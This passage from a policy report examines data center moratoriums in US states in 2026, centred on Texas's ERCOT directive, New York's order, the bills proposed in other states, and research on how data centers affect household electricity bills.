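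TCEQ had trouble carrying out the directive. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two environmental groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Some were for construction permits, which TCEQ suspended. It then shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper applications that staff could review. A pause is hard to enforce when a computer can approve an application before anyone notices that it is for a data center. The shutdown also inconvenienced applicants with no connection to data centers.

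The permit pause lasted less than eight weeks. On November 13, ten days after the election, Abbott's office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and TCEQ returned to normal reviews. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that the agency had resumed reviews without sharing the results with communities or explaining how it would use them. Her group called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

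Her objection is hard to answer. Abbott had made the pause depend on ERCOT completing its review, but ERCOT had only finished collecting data, and its report was still four weeks away. TCEQ said it would evaluate applications under all applicable laws, but those laws had not changed since September, so the data could have little influence on permits TCEQ issued before the report came out.

### Which projects have to wait

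The Directive applies to data centers in ERCOT's interconnection process. Abbott set no minimum size, but ERCOT in effect did by deciding whom to question.

| Project | Does ERCOT question it? | Does the Directive hold it up? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW data center in Batch Zero | Yes | Yes |
| 50 MW data center seeking a connection | Yes | Probably |
| 20 MW data center | No | Probably not |
| Data center already running | Only if it seeks more power or is in Batch Zero | No, though an expansion may have to wait |
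| Campus with its own gas plant and no grid connection | No | No |
| 100 MW data center in El Paso | No | No |
| 200 MW factory in Batch Zero | Yes | Not directly |

The 50 MW project is uncertain because it goes through its local utility's process rather than Batch Zero. ERCOT questions its developer, and the letter's wording is broad enough to cover it, but the exceptions ERCOT requested on August 10 were all about Batch Zero. For a 20 MW project, a cautious utility might wait for guidance even though ERCOT has sent no questions.

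The Directive does not bar approval of factories, but a manufacturer in Batch Zero still has to wait with the 250 data centers that applied alongside it. ERCOT studies the whole batch together because one customer's demand affects how much power is left for the others.

The audit does not cover the Amazon-backed gas plant in Pecos County, because the campus it would supply has no connection to ERCOT. The September pause on permits could have stopped a similar project that still needed an air permit, but the Pecos County plant already had one. If the Directive has a lasting effect on where developers get their power, it may be to make private gas plants more attractive. That would reduce strain on the grid but expose people living near the plants to their emissions.

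ERCOT's grid serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. El Paso belongs to the western grid, and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas belong to two other multistate grids. Developers in those areas did not need ERCOT's approval, so only the permit pause affected them.

### The legal force of the letter

A Texas governor has less formal control over state agencies than Abbott's letter suggests. The state constitution divides executive power among several elected officials, and the legislature gives most regulatory powers directly to agencies. Abbott did not issue the Directive as an executive order or cite a law that lets a governor stop grid connections.

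The Directive binds developers only to the extent that the PUCT and ERCOT put it into effect under their own powers. State law gives the PUCT complete authority over ERCOT's operations, and ERCOT's rules need the commission's approval. On August 10, ERCOT filed a request for the commission to excuse it from ERCOT's own deadlines, which would have been unnecessary if the governor's letter had already done so.

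In practice the regulators had strong reasons to comply. The governor appoints the PUCT's five members, with the state Senate's consent, and chooses its chair. After a winter storm left millions of Texans without power in February 2021, all three commissioners then serving resigned within about a month, the last at Abbott's request. The governor has less direct influence on ERCOT's board, because a committee chosen by the governor, lieutenant governor and House speaker selects most of the board's members.

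Courts have occasionally ruled on a governor's instructions after someone outside the government objected. In 2005, Governor Rick Perry ordered faster permit hearings for new power plants, when utilities were planning many coal plants. A state district judge ruled in 2007 that Perry had no authority to impose the faster schedule on the officials who ran the hearings. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and Perry had issued a formal executive order, but the case shows that a governor's instructions can fail when the legislature has given the decision to someone else.

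A developer's chances in court would depend on why ERCOT refused a connection. The rules of Batch Zero, which the PUCT approved in June, already let ERCOT remove a project over a false sworn statement, so a developer removed for that reason would have a weak case. A developer that lost its place for refusing to name its investors could argue that no rule required it to name them when it applied, and that the PUCT must normally give notice and take comments before adopting a new requirement. Few developers would want to bring that case, since they would still need ERCOT's cooperation afterward.

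### Is it a moratorium?

KERA News, in *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026), and The Texas Tribune both called the pause a moratorium. Gibson Dunn told its clients that the Directive "is not a moratorium on data center development". The disagreement is partly about what has stopped. The word fits because Abbott temporarily halted one kind of approval. But developers could still buy land, obtain zoning, order equipment and build, so Gibson Dunn is correct about development as a whole.

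The pause also held up fewer projects than a halt to all approvals normally would, because most Batch Zero projects needed further study and could not have received their results before April 2027 even without the audit. In the first few months, the projects with the most to lose were those that ERCOT considered ready for its stability tests, at most 23 in the August and November rounds. How much the other projects lose depends on how late the Batch Zero results are.

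Sid Miller, the agriculture commissioner, who had been asking for a real moratorium since May, called the Directive "all hat and no cattle", meaning big talk with nothing behind it. His criticism was too harsh on the pause, which did interrupt the state's main process for approving large connections, but fairer on permanent rules. Miller and other critics wanted Abbott to call a special session to pass such rules, but he would not commit to one, according to *Abbott Won’t Commit to Special Session on Data Centers* (Towery, 2026). Abbott presented the Directive as a way to gather information for the regular session in January and protect the grid in the meantime.

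Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, similarly dismissed his measures as an election-year pause. On October 22, two days after the report on the 35 permitting actions, she wrote on X that Abbott was still approving data centers despite his pause, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). She was right about the environmental permits, but the 35 actions don't show that ERCOT had approved any connections.

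Skybox Datacenters, a Dallas developer, and Mara, a bitcoin miner that also develops large data centers, responded within a week by joining a growing group of operators committing to the standards Abbott had asked for (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Power companies endorsed ERCOT's plan to study projects in batches. Both positions were in the companies' interest. An established developer can answer the audit's questions easily and gains if weaker competitors drop out of the queue, and power companies want to know which of their future customers are real.

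### A new governor

Abbott lost to Hinojosa on November 3. She had trailed by 6 or 7 points in summer polls but had about 56% of the vote in the election-night count, according to *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026). No Democrat had won the governorship since Ann Richards in 1990. Democrats also won a majority in the Texas House.

Martin and Baddour (2026) reported in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* that public anger over data centers was one cause of the Democrats' success. It is difficult to tell how much it contributed. The timing is consistent with their account, since Hinojosa made data centers a main theme in the last weeks of her campaign and promised to "stop the data center takeover". But Calvin Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, told Radcliffe just before the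 result that Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong "except to be a visible member of Team Red". A general swing against Republicans would explain much of the outcome. Either way, the Directive was not enough to prevent Abbott's defeat.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on all data center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that the laws she wants would require data center companies to hire skilled, licensed union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. Her pause would last longer than Abbott's audit and, like New York's original three-year bill, would depend on new rules.

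She will face the same legal limits as Abbott, with fewer loyal officials. The PUCT's members serve staggered six-year terms, and a Texas governor can remove only her own appointees, and only with the support of two-thirds of the senators present. She can replace the chair immediately but not the majority. She also cannot order cities to stop issuing zoning or building permits. In July her campaign suggested an emergency executive order, which would give her wider powers if she declared a disaster. Abbott used disaster powers at the Mexican border for years, renewing the declaration every month. But growth in electricity demand does not fit easily under a disaster law, and developers would have more to gain from challenging such an order than a delay of a few months.

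Abbott remains governor until January 19. If the PUCT accepts ERCOT's findings on December 17, he could declare the audit complete and let approvals resume for about a month before Hinojosa could stop them again. Any rush of approvals would probably involve the base-load projects, since the others still need their study results.

The industry has reacted to Hinojosa's victory with some alarm. Kearney and Crooks (2026) wrote in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* that it had plunged the industry into uncertainty. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States would be in Texas, according to a CNN estimate that Bickerton cites. The Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building, and President Trump said he would work with states that want the projects. Developers could build in other states, but few have both cheap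 land and abundant energy as Texas does, and projects there may also face opposition.

### Bills for the 2027 session

Legislators filed more than 1,200 bills, on all subjects, on November 9, the first day they could, according to Ardary (2026) in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*. By the end of that week, Senator Charles Perry, a Lubbock Republican who has worked on water policy for years, had announced a proposal on data centers. The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources* (2026) describes the proposal as meant to protect water supplies and communities from the effects of data centers.

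A bill from a Republican senator suggests that the issue will not divide the legislature strictly along party lines. Abbott's June proposals, such as efficient cooling and making data centers pay their own grid costs, could also attract Democratic votes, though he will no longer be in office to sign them. Hinojosa's demand for union labor will be harder to pass because Texas Republicans have long opposed a union role in hiring. In most sessions only about one bill in seven becomes law, so early filings are a poor guide to what the state will adopt.

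How long Hinojosa's pause would have to last depends largely on the legislative calendar. The session opens on January 12 and ends on May 31. Legislators normally cannot pass bills in the first 60 days, which run until mid-March, unless the governor declares the subject an emergency. Hinojosa could make that declaration as soon as she takes office, and a bill passed with two-thirds of both houses could take effect immediately. Without that majority, a new law would take effect on August 30 at the earliest, more than a year after Abbott's letter. If the houses cannot agree on a bill, she would have to either end her moratorium without the protections she promised or call a special session, which Abbott would not do.

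## How the two measures compare with bans debated in other states

By the time Hochul and Abbott acted, legislators in 15 states had proposed bills to halt data centers, but none had become law. News reports in early August listed the two governors' measures with these bills. Most of the details were right, but the reports mixed proposals with measures already in force, and some made temporary pauses look like bans.

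### Three August reports

On August 5, *The AI boom just hit a wall* in Tom's Guide listed Texas first among the states it said were considering a ban on all new data centers. Stan wrote on August 10 that New York and Texas had joined the pushback. On August 11, Fadilpasic counted 15 states that had tried to impose moratoriums.

Tom's Guide took most of its list from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan organization that tracks state bills. NCSL listed eight states where legislators had introduced a moratorium, carried one over to the next session or passed one: Delaware, Georgia, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Vermont and Virginia. Bills had failed in six others: Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin. Tom's Guide left out Maine, where the governor had vetoed a moratorium in April. Maine brings the total to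 15, so Fadilpasic's count is correct.

NCSL's earlier count, on June 2, was 14 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. The Rockefeller Institute of Government also listed 14 states on June 8. Its list matches the later one but lacks Delaware.

Texas was not on NCSL's list because its legislature did not meet in 2026 and the state had no bill. Tom's Guide added Texas after The Texas Tribune reported on the Directive, but the phrase "considering banning" was wrong because Abbott had already acted, and he had paused approvals until an audit was complete rather than imposed a ban.

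Tom's Guide and Fadilpasic also both gave New York's threshold as 20 MW, the figure in the unsigned Act, instead of the Order's 50 MW. Someone planning a 30 MW data center in New York would have concluded from either article that the state had stopped the project, when DEC could still process its permits. Stan gave the correct threshold and noted that the Texas pause had no fixed end date and did not rest on a new law, which makes that article the most reliable of the three on what the governors had done.

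### What each measure would stop

Only the bills in Georgia, Maryland, Michigan and New Hampshire would have applied to new data centers of any size, although Virginia's 1 MW threshold would have exempted very few. Five of the 15 bills covered only data centers of 100 MW or more, twice the Order's threshold. All 15 were nominally temporary. The only proposal for a permanent statewide ban came from Ohio, where campaigners want to amend the state constitution.

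The table groups the measures by what they stop. It includes Ohio's amendment and a New Jersey bill from September.

| Measure | What it stops | Smallest data center covered | When it ends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, the Directive | Approval of grid connections | No minimum stated | When regulators finish the audit | In force |
| New York, the Order | DEC's discretionary permits | 50 MW | When DPS finishes its study; target July 2027 | In force |
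| New York, the Act | New DEC approvals | 20 MW | One year after signing | Passed, not signed |
| Maine, LD 307 | State and local approvals | 20 MW | November 1, 2027 | Vetoed |
| Michigan, HB 5594 and 5595 | Approvals by local governments and the utility regulator | No minimum | April 2027 | Pending until the end of the year |
| Georgia, HB 1059 | Local permits | No minimum | December 2028 | Expired |
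| South Carolina, H 5526 | Local approvals | 5 MW | When the legislature adopts an oversight framework | Expired |
| Delaware | Permits | 100 MW | January 2027 | Expired |
| Minnesota, HB 4888 and SB 4298 | Permits | 100 MW | After a report by the utility regulator, and no earlier than July 2027 | Failed |
| Virginia, HB 1515 | Final approvals | 1 MW | When utilities have met all pending connection requests, or July 2028 | Carried over to 2027 |
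| Pennsylvania, HB 2533 | New "high impact" data centers | 25 MW | After three years | Expired |
| New Jersey, A5482 | New data centers | 10 MW | After six months | Introduced |
| Maryland, HB 120 | Construction and permits | No minimum | When the legislature passes a law on pairing data centers with power plants | Failed |
| New Hampshire, HB 1265 | Construction | No minimum | After one year | Failed |
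| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | Construction | 100 MW | November 2029 | Failed |
| South Dakota, SB 232 | Construction and expansion | 50 MW | June 30, 2027 | Failed |
| Vermont, S 205 | Siting and construction | 100 MW | 2030 | Expired |
| Wisconsin, SB 1061 and AB 1099 | Operation | 100 MW | When certain conditions are met | Failed |
| Ohio, constitutional amendment | Construction | Above 25 MW | Never | Campaign aiming for the 2027 ballot |

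Texas is the only state in the table that stopped grid connections, and New York's two measures are the only ones confined to a state environmental agency. Most of the bills would have stopped construction or covered the permits that towns and counties issue. A legislature can usually take powers from local governments, but a governor acting alone generally has to work through state agencies. Hochul and Abbott therefore did not restrict local approvals, while Georgia's bill would have barred counties from permitting data centers until the end of 2028, even if they wanted them.

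Unlike most of the bills, the two governors' measures also have no set end date. Of the 18 temporary measures in the table, 11 have a set date or a fixed term. The Order and the Directive last until an agency finishes its work, so a developer in either state cannot know the end date in advance. Maryland's bill was even less predictable because its end date depended on the legislature passing another law.

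Trackers that count the same states can list quite different measures for them. In April, The Star's *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) listed a different Georgia bill, HB 1012, whose pause would have ended on March 1, 2027, and spared projects approved before July 2026. For Michigan it listed a resolution calling for a pause on state incentives, which would not have stopped anyone from building.

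NCSL's label "introduced" also made the movement look stronger than it was. Legislatures in Delaware, Georgia, South Carolina and Vermont had finished the regular business of their two-year terms by August, and unpassed bills normally expire when the term ends. Pennsylvania's term ended on November 30. Moratorium bills are therefore still pending in only four states: New York, Michigan, New Jersey and Virginia. Sponsors elsewhere can file new bills in January.

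### Maine's veto

Maine came closest to enacting a moratorium by statute. LD 307, sponsored by Democratic State Representative Melanie Sachs, would have barred towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting or approving applications for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, according to w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). A new council in the state's energy department would have studied the industry in the meantime. According to Maine Conservation's *Governor Mills Vetoes Bill to Pause Large Scale AI Data Center Development* (2026), the council was to recommend ways to shield consumers from higher costs and limit the harm to water, land and air.

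The legislature passed the bill in April with the support of nearly all its Democrats. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24.

Mills wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project in the town of Jay, on the site of the former Androscoggin paper mill. The mill had closed in 2023, and earlier plans to redevelop the site had failed.

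Mills gave several reasons for treating Jay differently. The town had worked on the plan for two years, and the project was under contract and had received several permits. It was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to NTD's *Maine Governor Vetoes Landmark Legislation to Temporarily Ban Data Centers*. The developers also planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which Mills said would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent, including higher bills for other customers. This last argument is the weakest, because reusing power lines does not add to the supply of electricity, and a large new customer at an old mill can still raise the price of power for everyone else.

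Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" and said legislators had heard from thousands of worried residents. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported on the day of the veto that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override it. The legislature sustained the veto the following week.

Mills issued an executive order that provided for the bill's study but not its pause. *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*, from the Maine Governor's Office, describes a council that will recommend how to protect the environment and ratepayers while allowing "responsible economic development". On the day of the veto, Mills had also signed LD 713, which excludes data centers statewide from Maine's business tax incentive programs, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision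 on LD 307*, also from the Governor's Office.

An exemption for complete applications, like the one in Hochul's Order, might have saved Maine's bill, because a project as advanced as the one in Jay could have qualified for the exemption on at least some of its permits. Hochul wrote her own exemptions, but Maine's governor could only accept or reject the legislature's text.

Bisnow reported in June that a similar bill could return with an exemption for Jay. Mills cannot sign it, because her second term ends in January 2027 and Maine limits governors to two consecutive terms.

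### Why other bills failed

Most of the bills never reached a governor. In South Dakota, a Senate committee tabled the moratorium in February, according to KBIA (2026). In March the state adopted SB 135, which preserves the power of local governments to regulate, limit or prohibit data centers. The South Dakota law takes nearly the opposite approach to Georgia's bill. It lets legislators respond to angry residents without deciding for the whole state, but it doesn't help residents whose county commissioners want the project.

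Oklahoma's SB 1488 had a Republican sponsor in a legislature that Republicans control. It would have stopped data centers of 100 MW or more for three years while utility regulators studied their effects on water supplies, electricity rates and property values. The bill missed key deadlines, MultiState reported, and died without a vote by the full legislature.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and a Democrat from Loudoun County, the center of the industry, sponsored its moratorium bill. Democrats controlled both houses but shelved the bill for the year. Bisnow counted more than 60 data center bills in the same session, so legislators had many less drastic options. A tax on the electricity that data centers use, the first of its kind, did become law, according to a September white paper from McGuireWoods (2026). A tax raises money only if the industry keeps operating, so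 a state with many data centers has a reason to prefer a tax to a freeze.

Governors were an obstacle even where the legislature was willing to restrict data centers. Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer said she opposed any effort to block data centers, so sponsors there could expect a veto. In Vermont, Governor Phil Scott vetoed H.727, which would have set conditions for large data centers without pausing them.

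Vermont Governor Scott vetoed H.727, a data center bill that the Senate had passed 26–3. ION Analytics (2026) counted the veto as a defeated moratorium, but the moratorium was a separate bill, S 205. In *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto*, James, a state representative whose committee had worked on H.727, wrote that the bill would have required a full review of any large project and an annual payment to help Vermonters cut their energy costs. Scott objected to the "broader message" the bill might send, and the House failed to override the veto, 83–52, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*. All 52 Republicans present voted with the governor. Many members were absent, and the override fell seven votes short of the 90 it needed from the 135 cast.

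States did pass other kinds of data center laws. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) found that legislatures had enacted or adopted 47 measures in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Of these, sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back incentives, and twelve called for data collection or a study.

### What other states did from August to December

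No other state followed with a pause on permits or grid connections. Two days after the Directive, Aton reported that governors and state lawmakers had been "iffy" about following New York, and that cities and counties were taking the lead from them.

In New Jersey, activists counted 93 towns with data center bans by early September (Hayes, 2026, *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers*). That is about one in six of the state's municipalities. Environmental groups also wanted a statewide moratorium, but Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, refused. She argued that data centers suit some towns and not others, and that each town should decide for itself (Kahn, 2026, *Sherrill*).

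Sherrill had shown she was willing to use executive power by freezing utility rate increases on her first day in office. But New Jersey shares a grid with a dozen other states, so data centers in Virginia or Ohio can raise its electricity prices regardless of its own policies. She concentrated on adding power plants, and in August she signed two laws. One requires data centers to report their water and electricity use, and the other ends a two-year-old, $500 million tax credit program. In September, legislators introduced the six-month moratorium anyway, though it would need her signature.

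Several other states also halted new tax incentives for data centers. Arizona's budget stopped new tax credits for three years from July 1. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois paused new incentive agreements from the same date, and Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio had suspended new requests for tax exemptions by September. All three states have many projects, and Tom's Guide named them in August as growing hubs, in contrast to states that were turning against the industry. Their governments were already reconsidering the incentives by then.

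A pause on incentives is much weaker than a pause on permits because it makes a project more expensive but still lets the developer build. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) called New York the first state to halt large projects by executive authority. That remains accurate even though Pritzker's order took effect two weeks earlier, because his order paused only incentives.

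Ohio's proposed amendment would prohibit new data centers with a peak load above 25 MW, which would rule out most modern ones, according to The VW independent's *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot* (2026). Conserve Ohio, the group behind it, needed about 413,000 valid signatures to put it to voters in November 2026. The group fell short, as The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reported in June, and is now aiming for 2027.

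The November election made it harder to get Ohio's proposed data center ban on the ballot, because the state requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the latest race for governor. Every 100,000 additional votes raise the requirement by 10,000 signatures, and *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that turnout set a record. Ohioans also voted against data centers in local measures, which gave the campaign some encouragement.

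Voters in 10 states decided local measures on November 3, and nearly all the results went against data centers, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributed the results to concerns about electricity bills, land use and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) added pollution to these concerns and noted that Black environmental organizers had been fighting it for years.

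These results are a poor guide to how Ohio would vote statewide. Local measures reach the ballot mostly in places where residents have already organized against a project, and voters in Cleveland or Columbus may care less about a data center planned for farmland two counties away. A local ban is also a smaller decision than a state constitutional ban, which legislators could not repeal without another statewide vote.

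### Imitation or a common cause

Judging by the dates, other states were more likely reacting to the same rising utility bills and local protests than copying New York and Texas. Fourteen of the 16 states with moratorium bills, counting New Jersey, had them by June 8, more than a month before the Order. Delaware's regular session ended on June 30, so its bill almost certainly came before the Order too. Ohio's petition drive had already missed its first deadline.

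New Jersey's bill is the only one that clearly came later, and New Jersey, as a neighbor, is a likely place for New York's example to spread. But the bill's 10 MW threshold and six-month term match neither the Order nor the Act. Its sponsors may have taken the general idea from New York and chosen their own terms, but the 93 local bans in New Jersey could also have prompted the bill.

No official in another state appears to have cited the Order or the Directive as a reason to adopt a similar pause. Republicans' silence is weak evidence that the Order did not influence them, since they would gain nothing by crediting Hochul. Sherrill's choice of another policy is better evidence, because she belongs to Hochul's party, faced similar complaints about electricity prices and knew what New York had done.

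Abbott acted only 20 days after Hochul, but the reasons in his letter all concerned Texas. He had also demanded changes from the same regulators in June, before any New York freeze took effect. His choice to target grid connections also came from Texas's own circumstances. New York's example may have made a pause look less politically risky, though nothing Abbott said in public confirms this.

The case that states copied one another is stronger for the bills. A week after the Maine veto, McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) warned that LD 307 had given other legislatures "a concrete legislative template". Maine's bill and New York's both set a 20 MW threshold and combine a pause with a study. But New York's sponsors proposed that threshold on February 6, two months before Maine's legislature passed its bill, so they could have borrowed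 only from a draft. Advocates could also explain the resemblance. Food & Water Watch was campaigning nationally, and sponsors in different states can end up with similar bills when the same groups bring them the idea.

Local opposition also gave governors less reason to adopt a statewide pause. Stan, citing Heatmap, reported that developers had scrapped roughly 71% of contested proposals in Michigan and 56% in Indiana. Neither state had a statewide pause, and Michigan's governor opposed one.

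## The case for and against a statewide pause

Supporters of a statewide pause argue mainly that data centers raise household electricity bills, strain the grid and use too much water. Opponents reply that a pause drives away investment and sends projects elsewhere. Even a valid complaint does not always justify a pause, because a state can often write a new rule while construction continues. A pause helps if projects approved in the meantime would not be covered by the rule, or would do damage that the state could not undo.

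### How grid costs reach household bills

State regulators decide how much a utility may collect for its lines and substations. They usually multiply the value of the equipment by a permitted rate of return, add operating expenses, and divide the total among customers, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review that Google's philanthropic arm supported.

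If a utility spent $500 million on grid upgrades for a campus that the developer then canceled, the cost would be $200 for each of 2.5 million households. The utility would normally collect the money over decades, plus a return. At 7% over 30 years, each household would pay about $16 a year, or nearly $500 in all. In practice, businesses would share the cost, so households would pay less.

A campus that opens can have the opposite effect. A utility with costs of $2 billion a year and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) charges an average of 20 cents per kWh. If a new data center buys 1 billion kWh and adds $150 million to the utility's costs, the average falls to 19.5 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to 20.9 cents. The average is more likely to fall on grids with spare capacity. The Columbia review cites an estimate that each gigawatt of new data centers could cut household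 bills by 1 to 2% at PG&E, a California utility that uses only 45% of its grid's capacity.

In New York, Texas and many other states, power plants compete in a wholesale market where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for all of them. A data center that pays for every power line it needs can still raise other customers' bills, because its demand can require a more expensive plant to run.

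### Studies that point in different directions

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centers lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Watten and Blanford work at the utility industry's Electric Power Research Institute. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers look harmless. To account for this, the three researchers used the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. The plan helps predict where data centers went, because companies laid much of the country's fiber-optic cable along those highways, but it should have little direct effect on recent electricity prices.

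By this method, doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5%, and capacity growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's price by about 6%. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor by the usual statistical test, but a second test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. States with long highways may also have more room for cheap wind and solar farms, but Watten and colleagues got similar results after accounting for new power plants by type.

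The bigger problem is that they studied ten years in which the whole country added 21.3 GW of data centers and many grids had capacity to spare. The researchers warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, points out that their data stop just before 2025, when household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers' share of the country's electricity use will rise from 4.5% to between 9.5% and 15% by the end of the decade.

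The same laboratory had found that states with faster-growing demand generally had smaller price increases from 2019 to 2024. This correlation may reflect the effect of demand on prices, developers' preference for cheap power, or both. Texas was among the states where inflation-adjusted prices had been falling, but they rose there in 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

Some news reports cite a University of Michigan study, *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?* (Nguyen and Green, 2025), as evidence that data centers raise electricity rates. Nguyen and Green base that claim on a 2024 Washington Post article and did not measure the effect themselves. They also note that Michigan's household rates have risen 25% since a large data center went up in 2017. Consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so Michigan's household electricity became slightly cheaper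 after inflation.

Better evidence of harm comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey. PJM pays power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks, and it normally buys this capacity at auction three years ahead. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year. It has since stayed above $320, even with price caps, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

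PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much of this is due to data centers by recalculating auctions without them. Data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, and for $29.4 billion, or 46%, over the last four auctions, Utility Dive reported. The $6.3 billion is about $94 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory, though businesses pay much of it. PJM cautions that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own their plants or buy capacity under separate contracts, Power Magazine reported.

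The PJM result doesn't contradict the finding for 2015 to 2024, because the first of the expensive auctions affected bills from June 2025, after Watten's data end. PJM also bases its auctions on forecasts, so customers have been paying for data centers that don't exist yet. RTO Insider, a trade publication, argued that this had probably cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, since most of the projects requesting power may never receive it.

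Comparisons between neighboring places are less useful for measuring the total cost. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, compared household bills in ZIP codes where a data center had opened with bills in places without one. But as the lab points out, utilities usually set household rates for their whole territory, so people two counties away may pay as much of the cost as those next door. The lab therefore also ran an analysis by utility territory.

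### What carries over to Texas and New York

Neither state belongs to PJM. Texas has no capacity auction, so a shortage there mainly raises wholesale power prices. New York has capacity auctions but holds them months rather than years before delivery, so a proposed but unbuilt data center has much less effect on the price.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled the Texas grid in 2030 with 371 announced data center projects totaling 38.9 GW. In the main case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and new transmission lines the other 32%. The table converts the results into dollars for a home that uses 1,150 kWh a month, roughly the Texas average.

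| Case | Increase per kWh | Increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.64 cents | $19 |
| New gas plants also beside data centers | 0.92 cents | $11 |
| Data centers excluded when regulators divide the cost of new lines | 1.87 cents | $22 |
| Main case under the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 cents | $15 to $26 |

These estimates are not forecasts of actual bills, because the researchers left out winter, assumed that every announced project would open and take its power from the grid, and estimated the cost of new lines on a synthetic network that resembles the Texas grid. The transmission estimate covers only new lines, but data centers would also start paying for existing ones, which could offset some of the increase.

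In the model, the wholesale part of the increase was 1.12 cents with all of the announced capacity and still 0.71 cents with only half of it. Once a grid needs new power plants, prices have to rise enough to pay for them, even if demand grows less than developers plan. A pause that stopped half of the projects would therefore spare households only a little over a third of the wholesale increase.

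New York's electricity bills rose before many large data centers arrived. The state's average electricity price went up by more than 2 cents per kWh after inflation from 2019 to 2025, and falling electricity sales made the increase larger, according to Berkeley Lab figures in Utility Dive. Third Way, a think tank, also blames natural gas, whose price in New York rose 120% between 2024 and 2025. A freeze on data centers will not reverse the fall in electricity sales or the rise in gas prices. New data centers could even help offset falling sales by sharing the grid's fixed costs.

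But New York has little power to spare. The state has lost 4,315 MW of generating capacity since 2019 and added 2,274 MW, according to its grid operator, NYISO. Food & Water Watch points to cryptocurrency mining in the state, which it says costs upstate households $204 million a year through higher power prices. The group is campaigning for the moratorium, but its reasoning is consistent with the Texas model, in which most of the increase also came through the wholesale market.

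### Whether bills justify a pause

Most of the measures that would protect households are rules. A state can require a deposit before a utility builds anything, put data centers in their own rate class, or make them pay for a minimum amount of power even if they use less. Hochul proposed such a rule in January, six months before the Order. It would require large power users that bring few jobs or other benefits to generate their own electricity or pay more for it, according to Bloomberg's *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026).

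Evergreen Action, a climate advocacy group, objects that special rates for large customers usually cover the cost of power lines but leave other customers exposed to higher electricity prices. It wants states to require data centers to supply new clean energy. The Texas model offers some support for such a rule, though it used gas plants. Allowing these plants beside data centers cut the household increase by 44%. A developer who adds enough supply to meet its own demand raises other customers' prices less.

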